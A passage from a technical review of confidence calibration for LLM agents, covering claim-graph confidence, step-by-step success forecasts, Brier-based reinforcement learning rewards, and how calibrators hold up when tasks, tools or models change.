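On SkillsBench, the two models' stated confidences have similar ECE (0.46 and 0.41) but clearly different BAS scores. GPT-5.6 Sol must have stated near-certain confidence in many more failed runs than the other model. Rejecting every run would have given a BAS of 0, which is better than both models' stated confidence scored on EnterpriseOps-Gym and SkillsBench.

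Very negative BAS scores depend on where confidence is capped. A wrong result with a confidence of exactly 1 would score minus infinity, so King and colleagues say they cap confidence at 0.9999, which limits the loss to 8.21 per run. The score of −13.9 that they report for ten sampled verdicts is impossible under that cap, so they must have used a looser one there, and the size of that figure means little. BAS also weights every threshold equally, whereas a company that accepts only near-certain results cares about a small part of the range.

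The best graphs do as well as the flat confidence. Their Brier scores (0.20, 0.24 and 0.24) are also about the same as the flat confidence's (0.20, 0.24 and 0.25). So on these measures, Qwen's graphs are about as useful as knowing the agent's success rate. That helps with a new agent or task, where nobody knows the rate and a stated confidence would lead to heavy losses. A team that has already checked a few dozen runs would gain little from the graphs unless it also used their ranking.

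### Why multiplying lowers the error

The improvement in calibration comes from rating the claims separately and multiplying the ratings, not from drawing the graph. On separate development tasks, King and colleagues found that this method gave Qwen an ECE of 0.10. When they instead gave it a finished graph and asked for one overall confidence, the ECE was 0.35, compared with 0.38 when the prompt only suggested thinking in claims. The AUROC was 0.68 with the full method, 0.61 with the finished graph and 0.73 with the suggestion alone.

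Much of the improvement may come from multiplication lowering ratings that are too high. On development tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym, ECE was 0.51 for the average of the claim ratings, 0.28 for the lowest rating and 0.13 for the product. The lowest rating ranked runs slightly better than the product (AUROC 0.72 against 0.67), so the product's advantage was in the level of its confidence.

Multiplying the ratings lowers confidence more when there are more claims or the ratings are less generous. In the main test on EnterpriseOps-Gym, Qwen's graphs gave an average confidence of 0.39, the same as the success rate, while GPT-5.6 Sol's gave 0.15, which is much too low. Yet all three language models that checked samples of the graphs found that GPT-5.6 Sol's splits better preserved the meaning of the original claims. This suggests that Qwen's average confidence matches the success rate partly because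 errors happen to cancel.

If labelled runs are available, a simple correction to the stated confidence has much of the same effect. King and colleagues fitted a single temperature on the development tasks, which lowered the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence from 0.49 to 0.16 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and from 0.41 to 0.14 on SkillsBench, but did not help on SWE-bench Verified. With the same correction, the graphs reached 0.07 and 0.06. Some of the remaining gap on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where only 39% of runs succeeded, probably comes from the limit of temperature scaling described above, so Platt scaling might do better.

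### Cost and inspection

An estimate from Qwen's graphs costs about $0.04 to $0.07. The runs cost an average of $1.06 on SWE-bench Verified, $0.95 on SkillsBench and $0.15 on EnterpriseOps-Gym. Checking a run therefore adds at most about 7% to the cost of a software repair and roughly a quarter to a half to the cost of an office workflow. More reasoning did not make directly stated confidence as well calibrated as the graph estimates, even though it could cost more than a graph on SWE-bench Verified.

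The graph also records why a confidence is low. In one office task, the system rejected the agent's attempt to create a support case because the status it used was not allowed. The agent then corrected the status and completed the task. The graph included the rejected attempt as evidence but left out the correction. The claim that the agent had followed the rules was rated 0.10, and the overall confidence fell to 0.08, although two other claims were rated 0.95 and 0.93. A reviewer could trace the low figure to that claim, look up the step it cites and find the correction later in the record. King and colleagues did not test how often reviewers would do this.

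## Long runs: what confidence should predict at each step, and training for it

King and colleagues multiplied the ratings of separate claims to get a confidence for a finished run. Lin and colleagues explain why multiplying step confidences during a run can fail, even when every step confidence is calibrated. For example, if a task needs two steps and the agent is 90% sure of each, multiplying gives the task 81%. Lin and colleagues also measure how well agents forecast a task's outcome while working on it.

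### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated product

Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides both steps of a task. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the step confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

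The step confidences leave out the correlation ρ between the two outcomes. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For the coin, the last term is ρ/4, which adds 1/4 when the steps always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1) and subtracts 1/4 when exactly one of them always succeeds (ρ = −1). For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that both succeed from 81% to 85.5%.

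Multiplying the chances of success for each step gives the exact chance that every step succeeds, provided each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. For example, if one coin flip decides two steps and both succeed on heads, the factors are 1/2 and 1, and their product is 1/2. A calibrated step confidence may differ from this conditional chance, partly because the agent may have seen no sign of an earlier mistake.

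The correlation is probably usually positive in agents, since one mistake tends to cause others. Lin and colleagues measured it in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. A built-in planner computes how many steps remain to the goal, and they counted a step as right if it did not increase that number. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, the chance of 20 right steps in a row was 62%, while the product of the average success rates of those steps was 49%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%.

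Positive correlation therefore makes the product too low. If the product of an agent's confidences is far too high, something else must be the cause, usually overconfidence in the steps. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B 150 sets of four unrelated maths questions, with each set in one conversation. The model got all four right in 42% of the sets, but the product of its stated confidences averaged 84%. The product of its actual success rates was 37%. Overconfidence raised the estimate by 47 points, and ignoring the correlation lowered it by 5. In all four versions of this experiment, the ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product.

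### When the agent can repair a mistake

These calculations also assume that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent that mistypes a file path can read the error message and correct the command. Suppose the first attempt works with probability 0.6 and, if it fails, a second works with probability 0.5. The chance of success is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Multiplying the two step confidences gives 0.3, and no correlation term can correct this, because the task succeeds if either attempt works.

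If a step counts as right whenever the task can still succeed after it, then the task succeeds exactly when every step is right. This definition would solve the problem in theory, but nobody can observe the label during a run, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating task confidence.

In ALFWorld, agents often recovered from mistakes but rarely completed the task afterward. Among runs with at least one wrong step, the planner's remaining distance to the goal later returned to its value before the mistake in 60% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 63% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Only 10% and 8% of all runs with a mistake succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, which the agent uses up while undoing the damage. Harder games may also cause both the mistake and the failure. At the first wrong step, both models still stated about 85% confidence in their action.

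An agent can state at each step the probability that the whole task will succeed, which avoids multiplying step probabilities. This forecast can account for possible repairs and the number of steps left, and it needs no step labels.

### Scoring forecasts throughout a run

The trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) extends ECE to such forecasts. A checkpoint is a point in a run at which the agent states its task confidence, and the checkpoint's outcome is the final result of that run. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE computed over the checkpoints of all runs, so long runs get more weight because they have more checkpoints.

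Errors at different points in a run can cancel in TC-ECE. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 70 and always states a confidence of 0.6. Fifty of the successful runs end after the first checkpoint. The other 50 runs reach a second checkpoint, and 20 of them succeed. Of the 150 checkpoints, 90 (60%) belong to successful runs, so TC-ECE is 0. But the agent is 10 points too pessimistic at the first checkpoint and 20 points too optimistic at the second.

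Lin and colleagues found this pattern when an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. The agent's TC-ECE was 0.125. The table shows the gap at each step in percentage points, and the last column shows the gap after fitting a single isotonic regression to all checkpoints.

| Step | Runs reaching it | Average forecast | Success rate of these runs | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
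|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

Recalibration lowered TC-ECE to 0.028, but the forecasts at steps 4 to 6 stayed far too high. A single curve for all steps mostly fits the early checkpoints, which are much more numerous. Software that relied on the pooled figure would overtrust the agent most in runs that had already gone on too long.

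The agent became less confident after step 3, but not fast enough. Two thirds of all runs took exactly three steps, and 77% of those succeeded. The runs still going at step 4 are therefore mostly the difficult ones, so a forecast has to fall sharply just to stay accurate as the mix of runs changes.

The same overconfidence in late steps appeared in all four combinations of model and task. In the next table, "early" means steps 1 and 2 on HotpotQA and steps 1 to 10 in ALFWorld, and "late" means steps 4 to 6 on HotpotQA and steps 41 to 50 in ALFWorld.

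| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more questions than Qwen2.5-32B but had twice the TC-ECE, at 0.248. Its late gap was measured at only 13 checkpoints, because it usually finished in two or three steps. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its next action was 31 points too low in the last ten steps, while its forecast for the task was 42 points too high. These errors have opposite signs, so a correction fitted to one would make the other worse.

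### A baseline that knows only the step number

Since long runs fail more often, a program could predict failure by counting steps. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the probability of success from the step number, and tested it on runs not used for fitting. The table compares its predictions with the agents' stated forecasts and with the running product of their step confidences.

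| Tasks and model | TC-ECE, forecast | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, forecast | AUROC, product | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better than the stated forecast on both measures. Llama's forecasts ranked checkpoints from failed runs above those from successful ones, so a monitor would have done better without them. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecast ranked checkpoints slightly better than the step number, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's forecast ranked them significantly better than the step number, which did no better than chance (AUROC 0.495) because Gemini's runs were so short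 and similar in length.

The product of step confidences ranked runs better than the forecast did in all three rows. This may have little to do with the confidences themselves, because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step and so partly reflects the number of steps.

The step number predicts the outcome well in ALFWorld because easy games end early. Games of the easiest type took 16 steps on average and the agent solved 97% of them, while games of the hardest type took 46 steps and it solved 14%. A fair baseline can use only the steps taken so far. On HotpotQA, adding the final length of the run raised the AUROC to 0.645, but that length is unknown until the run ends.

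Losing to a step counter is a poor result for a forecast, but a useful forecast has to distinguish between runs at the same step, which the counter can't do. It gives every run at step 10 the same probability, so it can't help choose which of those runs to stop. A comparison over all steps also gives credit for ranking step 3 of one run above step 30 of another, a choice that rarely comes up in practice.

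Fitting a correction to past outcomes won't help a forecast distinguish successful runs from failed ones if the forecast contains no information about which will succeed. After isotonic regression, Llama's forecasts in ALFWorld had a TC-ECE below 0.001 but an AUROC of 0.498. Their Brier score was 0.098, the same as that of a constant forecast at the success rate. Improving the ranking requires changing the forecast itself, which training can try to do.

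### A reward for honest forecasts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the outputs that earn a high reward more likely. A reward based on the Brier score pays 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and this penalty is zero when c = p, so an agent gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of success. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.79 if it states 0.3, but 0.43 if it states 0.9.

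*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to single answers. Models that learn to reason usually receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong guesses aren't penalized and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the reward is y − (c − y)², where y is the usual 1 or 0 and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is still highest at c = p, and the p² term also rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right.

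This second property does not hold for every scoring rule that rewards honesty. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence scores 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19 on average. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. Under RLCR, the same two answers score 0.25 and 0.

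Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. After training for correctness alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always reported full confidence would get the same scores. With RLCR, the model was right 62.1% of the time, its ECE fell to 0.03, and its AUROC rose to 0.69. Its Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.235 it would get by reporting 62.1% confidence in every answer. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained only to judge the first one's answers, did nearly as well (ECE 0.07, AUROC 0.66) but required running two models. On six other datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training for correctness alone.

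### From single answers to whole runs

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara, applies the Brier reward to every step of a run. At each step, the agent writes an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the task will eventually succeed, given everything it has seen so far. In the formula, this chance is p, and the run's final result is y for every step. Related methods, such as CAR for agents that use tools, instead reward confidence that matches the correctness of the current answer or step.

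Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B, without letting it act, on recorded runs from ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. The table shows how well the agent's confidence and two simple predictors ranked the steps of other recorded runs, measured by AUROC. One predictor uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The other is the model's average token entropy before this training.

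| Environment | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Step number and length | Trained, without their effect | Token entropy, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Training improved the ranking in all three environments, but in two of them the step number and output length alone ranked steps better than the trained confidence did. To test whether the confidence contained anything more, Hathidara predicted it from those two quantities and ranked the steps by what was left over. This ranking scored 0.63 to 0.81 after training, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before it, so the agent had learned something that step number and output length don't explain.

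Two other comparisons make the gain look smaller. The untrained agent often left out its confidence, and the evaluation counted a missing value as 0.5, which pulls the AUROC towards chance. On the steps where it stated a confidence, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. The untrained model's token entropy was a better predictor than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and not far behind it in TextWorld and WebShop. After training, token entropy became less informative, and its AUROC fell below 0.5 in TextWorld and WebShop. Someone with access to token probabilities would therefore gain less from this training than the first two columns suggest. The WebShop figures are also uncertain, because only about 20 of the tested steps came from successful runs.

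The form of the reward made little difference to how well the agent's confidence ranked successes above failures. In WebShop, six versions reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when the agent received no reward for its confidence. One of the six uses the reward 1 − |c − y|, which is highest on average when the agent states 0 or 1 rather than its honest probability. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so this comparison can't show whether a reward for honesty improves calibration.

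### Training an agent on its own runs

Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. The agent attempted each training task six times, and a step earned credit if its run did better than the average of the six or if its confidence scored above the group's average. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), already uses repeated attempts, so no extra runs are needed to get the outcomes for scoring the confidence.

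All four versions of the confidence reward included a small bonus. In two versions, the bonus rewarded confidences that differed from the group's average. In the other two, it was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is meant to keep the agent from stating only 0 or 1. With this second bonus, the ordinary Brier reward is highest at c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4 instead of at c = p, so an agent with a 5% chance of success does best by stating about 18%. The two agents trained with this bonus stated 16% on average, although only about 5% of their steps belonged to successful runs. The bonus therefore explains at least part of their remaining miscalibration.

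The table gives results on 128 new tasks. The control agent had the same training but no reward for accurate confidence.

| Measure | Untrained | Control | Four trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
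| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56% to 66% |

The large drop in ECE mostly reflects the agents learning how rarely they succeed. Failed runs have more steps than successful ones, so a success rate of 20% per attempt becomes about 5% per step. Average confidence fell toward that rate, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Over all steps, the trained agents' probabilities were about as good as a constant. Using each agent's success rate per step as its confidence at every step would give Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores.

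The first three steps give better evidence of learning. On these steps, the trained agents' Brier scores were 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.15 to 0.16 of a flat confidence. The step number ranked these early steps no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Over all steps, however, it still ranked the trained agents' steps better than their own confidence did. The control's results stayed close to the untrained agent's, so the improvement comes from the reward for confidence. The trained agents solved about as many tasks as before training.

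### Recognising a hard task or a failing attempt

An agent's confidence can rank runs well because it reflects how hard each task is, or because it reflects whether an attempt is going wrong. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard one six times each, solving the easy task five times and the hard one once. It gives a confidence of 5/6 on every easy attempt and 1/6 on every hard one. These confidences are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC over all twelve attempts is 0.83. But they are all equal among attempts at the same task, so the AUROC within each task is 0.5. Such confidences help decide whether to give the agent a task, but not whether to abandon the present attempt and start again.

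To separate the two abilities, Hathidara also compared attempts at the same task with each other. In the first three steps, the AUROC of these comparisons was 0.61 for the untrained agent and 0.59 to 0.66 for the trained ones. On the tasks that allowed a direct comparison, all four trained agents did slightly worse than the untrained one, though none of the differences is significant. Only tasks with both successes and failures count, which left 7 to 13 per comparison. Hathidara had chosen this measure as the main test before the experiment, and no version of the reward passed it.

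The improvement in ALFWorld therefore seems to lie in recognising hard tasks, and in doing so earlier. With random sampling switched off, the untrained agent stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of each of 64 tasks. Once it had seen some feedback, it could already tell easy tasks from hard ones quite well. Training let the agent make some of this distinction at the first step, before the environment had given any feedback. After three steps, training did not improve the choice of which tasks to attempt. If the agents had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the trained ones would have succeeded 35% to 36% of the time and the untrained one 36%.

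The training signal may make this result more likely. When all six attempts at a task fail, every step of every attempt pushes the agent towards low confidence on that task, and the agent can't learn from the group what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. Hathidara suggests rewards that contrast attempts at the same task.

A separate agent trained in TextWorld gave a more promising but fragile result. On tasks that allowed a direct comparison, its AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. But averaged over each agent's own set of tasks, the AUROC for the first three steps was 0.48 before training and 0.51 after, no better than guessing, while the control reached 0.52. The increase may come partly from the agent stating a confidence more consistently, which the control experiment could not rule out.

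These live results come from small models, and each version of the reward had only one training run, so differences between the versions may be due to chance. With Qwen2.5-14B in ALFWorld, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but the 95% interval for the change includes zero. In WebShop, the live agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its attempts with or without training, too few to tell whether it could predict success.

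## When tasks, tools or agents change

Most tests so far used the same kind of task, the same tools and the same model as the data the confidence method was fitted on. A deployed agent meets harder tasks, gets new tools and eventually runs on a new model. Harder tasks may leave the ranking of proposals intact and only make the confidences too high, which is easy to correct. A new tool may fail in ways that the confidence signal doesn't reflect. A new model can change the signal itself, which may make the ranking unreliable too.

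### A harder mix of tasks

Suppose a calibrator assigns a confidence of 0.90 to 700 of 1,000 proposals, of which 630 are right, and 0.23 to the other 300, of which 70 are right. The confidences are calibrated, and the base rate of right proposals is 70%. The calibrator assigns the higher confidence to 90% of the right proposals and 23% of the wrong ones.

The agent then moves to tasks where only 35% of its proposals are right. If 90% of the right proposals and 23% of the wrong ones still get a confidence of 0.90, then 1,000 new proposals include 315 right and 152 wrong ones at that confidence, so only 67.5% of them are right. When a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4, the threshold for acting is 0.8, so the software executes every proposal rated 0.90. The predicted average gain is 0.5 per action, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.625.

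Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that a proposal is right equal the odds implied by the base rate, multiplied by how much more often right proposals get that confidence than wrong ones. If the second factor stays the same while the base rate changes from π to π′,

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the example, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.54/2.33 ≈ 0.23. A confidence of 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 2.08, so the corrected confidence is about 0.68. In Platt scaling, the correction adds ln 0.23 ≈ −1.47 to b and leaves a unchanged, so the order of the proposals stays the same.

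The correction is wrong if the confidence already reflects how hard each task is. Suppose the calibrator gives 0.90 on easy tasks and 0.23 on hard ones, and the base rate fell only because hard tasks became more common. Actions given a confidence of 0.90 are still correct 90% of the time. The table compares the two cases.

| | Old tasks | New tasks, signal unchanged | New tasks, confidence reflects difficulty |
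|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| Share of proposals given 0.90 | 70% | 47% | 17.5% |
| Success rate at 0.90 | 90% | 67.5% | 90% |
| Success rate at 0.23 | 23% | 7% | 23% |
| ECE without correction | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Calibration gets worse when the confidence signal stays the same, although the ranking of proposals is preserved. If confidence reflects difficulty, proposals remain calibrated but AUROC falls, because most of them are now hard and have the same low confidence.

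Adding a constant to the log-odds of every new confidence works in both cases, if the constant is chosen to make the average confidence equal the new base rate. That constant is −1.47 if the signal is unchanged and 0 if the confidences already reflect difficulty. Real changes may fall between these two cases or alter the signal in other ways, so the outcomes of some high-confidence actions are still worth checking.

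Both corrections need the new base rate, which someone has to measure on a random sample of proposals. A log of executed actions is no substitute, because it can overstate the rate. If the software executes only the proposals at 0.90, the log will show a success rate of 67.5%, almost twice the base rate of 35%. A small random sample also leaves considerable uncertainty. With 100 checked proposals, the 95% interval for a base rate of 35% is about 26% to 44%, so a confidence of 0.90 could be corrected to anywhere from 0.57 to 0.75.

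### Calibrators moved to other benchmarks

Holistic Trajectory Calibration predicts a run's success from its token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested how well it transfers to other tasks by fitting it on one benchmark and applying it unchanged to others. For GAIA, they fitted it on the seven other benchmarks together. For the version with fewer features, the table compares these transferred calibrators with ones fitted directly on the target benchmark.

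| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE, moved | ECE, direct | AUROC, moved | AUROC, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
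| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

Moving the calibrator from SimpleQA to HotpotQA or StrategyQA cost almost nothing. All three collections ask factual questions, so this is a mild change.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibrator moved from MMLU-Pro ranked runs as well as the direct one but was badly overconfident. The agent solved only about 10% of these questions, so an ECE of 0.504 implies an average confidence of about 0.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to a difference in reasoning patterns, since MMLU-Pro is multiple choice. That could explain a worse ranking, but the ranking didn't get worse. A drop in the success rate is a simpler explanation. The Brier scores of the direct calibrators suggest that the agent solved 80% to 90% of the tasks on StrategyQA and MATH500, where the MMLU-Pro calibrator worked well. If so, shifting its log-odds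 so that average confidence matches the 10% success rate would remove most of the error on Humanity's Last Exam.

The same shift would not be enough on GPQA, because the ranking also got worse. The transferred calibrator had an AUROC of 0.629, below the 0.649 from averaging token probabilities over the run, which needs no fitting.

On GAIA, the calibrator fitted on seven other benchmarks had a lower ECE than one fitted directly on GAIA, but it ranked runs less accurately and had a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233). Zhang and colleagues present it as a possible universal reliability layer, but its Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from giving every run a confidence of 0.5, whatever the success rate. The direct calibrator was also a weak baseline, because it had only 165 runs to learn from.

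### A correction that helps on two benchmarks and hurts on a third

Even a calibrator with a single parameter can fail to transfer to new tasks. King and colleagues fitted a temperature for each confidence score on development runs from 64 synthetic software repairs and 64 office workflows. They applied these temperatures to real software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), other office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and a kind of task missing from the development runs (SkillsBench). The table gives the ECE before and after the correction, with Qwen-3.8 27B as the estimating model.

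| Confidence | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.49 → 0.16 | 0.41 → 0.14 |
| Token probability of last action | 0.10 → 0.22 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.10 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.06 |

As with Platt scaling, the AUROC doesn't change.

The temperature went wrong by pulling almost every confidence to the middle of the scale, as the results for the token-probability score show. Its new ECEs on SWE-bench Verified and EnterpriseOps-Gym, where 73% and 39% of runs succeed, are what a constant confidence of about 0.51 would give, and its Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.25 are also consistent with this. Pulling confidences to the middle lowered the ECE on EnterpriseOps-Gym and SkillsBench, where the success rates of 39% and 49% are closer to a half, and raised it on SWE-bench Verified.

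### New tools and environments

The classifier in *MICE for CATs* uses the language model's layers and raw confidence to predict whether a tool call is correct. To test it on tools missing from its training data, the paper trains 50 versions, each on calls to 49 of the 50 tools, and tests each on the remaining tool. The language model, the style of the requests and the exact-match scoring stay the same.

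The next table gives the results for the random forest. Utility is averaged over all thresholds, using the same payoffs as the Behavioral Alignment Score. The last column gives the results for kernel regression, the simple recalibration of raw confidence, fitted on calls to all 50 tools.

| Model | Calibration error, tool included | Calibration error, tool left out | Utility, tool included | Utility, tool left out | Utility, kernel regression |
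|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.118 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.104 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.057 |

Leaving out the tool raised the forest's calibration error by about 0.02 and reduced its utility by 30% to 48%. The difference from kernel regression was then no longer statistically significant. For Llama3-8B, the forest's remaining utility of 0.096 is slightly below the 0.10 that a constant confidence equal to the success rate would give.

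The logistic version held up better. For Llama3-8B, its calibration error stayed almost the same (0.037 with the tool and 0.036 without), but its utility fell from 0.125 to 0.114. Since calibration barely changed, utility probably fell because the method was worse at distinguishing right calls from wrong ones, though the paper doesn't measure this separately.

This test is fairly mild because the left-out tool was new to the classifier but not necessarily to the agent, whose prompt still contained eight solved examples chosen for their similarity to the request. A newly added tool would often have no such examples. The paper also pools predictions for all 50 tools before scoring, so confidences that are too high for one tool and too low for another can cancel out. On the other hand, the comparison favours kernel regression, whose training data included every tool.

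There is less evidence about confidence trained by reinforcement learning. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes its TextWorld experiment as a transfer to a second environment, but it trains a new agent there instead of moving the one from ALFWorld. The experiment can show that the training procedure works in more than one environment, but not that the learned confidence carries over. Damani and colleagues ran a closer test, in which the ECE rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on other datasets.

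### The same benchmark with another agent framework

A Confidence Reasoning Graph, which multiplies a language model's ratings of claims about a run, has no fitted parameters that could go out of date. But the number of claims and how generous the ratings are could still change with the agent. King and colleagues built their graphs for runs from the OpenHands framework, then tried them on runs from two other coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. They kept SWE-bench Verified as the benchmark and Qwen as the rater.

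The table adds a method that gives the same confidence, 0.733, for every run. This is the average success rate of the earlier OpenHands runs. The method's scores can be calculated from the success rates of the new runs, which are 72.5% for Codex and 72.0% for Claude Code.

| Agent | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Stated | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
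| Codex | Graph | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Codex | Flat 0.733 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Claude Code | Stated | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Claude Code | Graph | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Claude Code | Flat 0.733 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The graphs were better calibrated than stated confidence for both agents. For Codex, they ranked the runs about as well as stated confidence did. For Claude Code, their ranking was close to chance, while stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.64, or 0.67 when the prompt suggested thinking in claims.

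The flat confidence did well because little changed in this test. The new agents succeeded almost exactly as often as the old ones, so the old success rate alone was better calibrated than the graphs. GPT-5.5 had also produced a third of the OpenHands runs, so only the Claude Code runs used a new agent model. A harder test would change both the framework and the success rate.

Changing the framework can also make a method unusable. King and colleagues left the token-probability score out of this comparison because it requires the exact text that the agent's model received before each action. That text may be impossible to recover from closed or cloud-hosted frameworks.

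### After a model update

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* measures token entropy on the same recorded steps before and after training the model, which incidentally tests how an update can affect a confidence signal. The situations and outcomes are fixed, so any change in how entropy ranks the steps comes from the model.

| Environment | AUROC of token entropy, before training | After training |
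|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TextWorld | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| WebShop | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Training made the model much more certain of its wording, and average entropy fell roughly sixfold. If the average entropy of a typical action fell from 0.6 to 0.1, for example, its confidence exp(−H) would rise from 0.55 to 0.90 without the action getting any better. In TextWorld and WebShop, the model also became most certain on steps from runs that failed. A calibrator fitted before the update would then give the higher confidences to the worse steps, and no correction for the base rate could repair that. (The WebShop figures rest on about 20 successful steps.)

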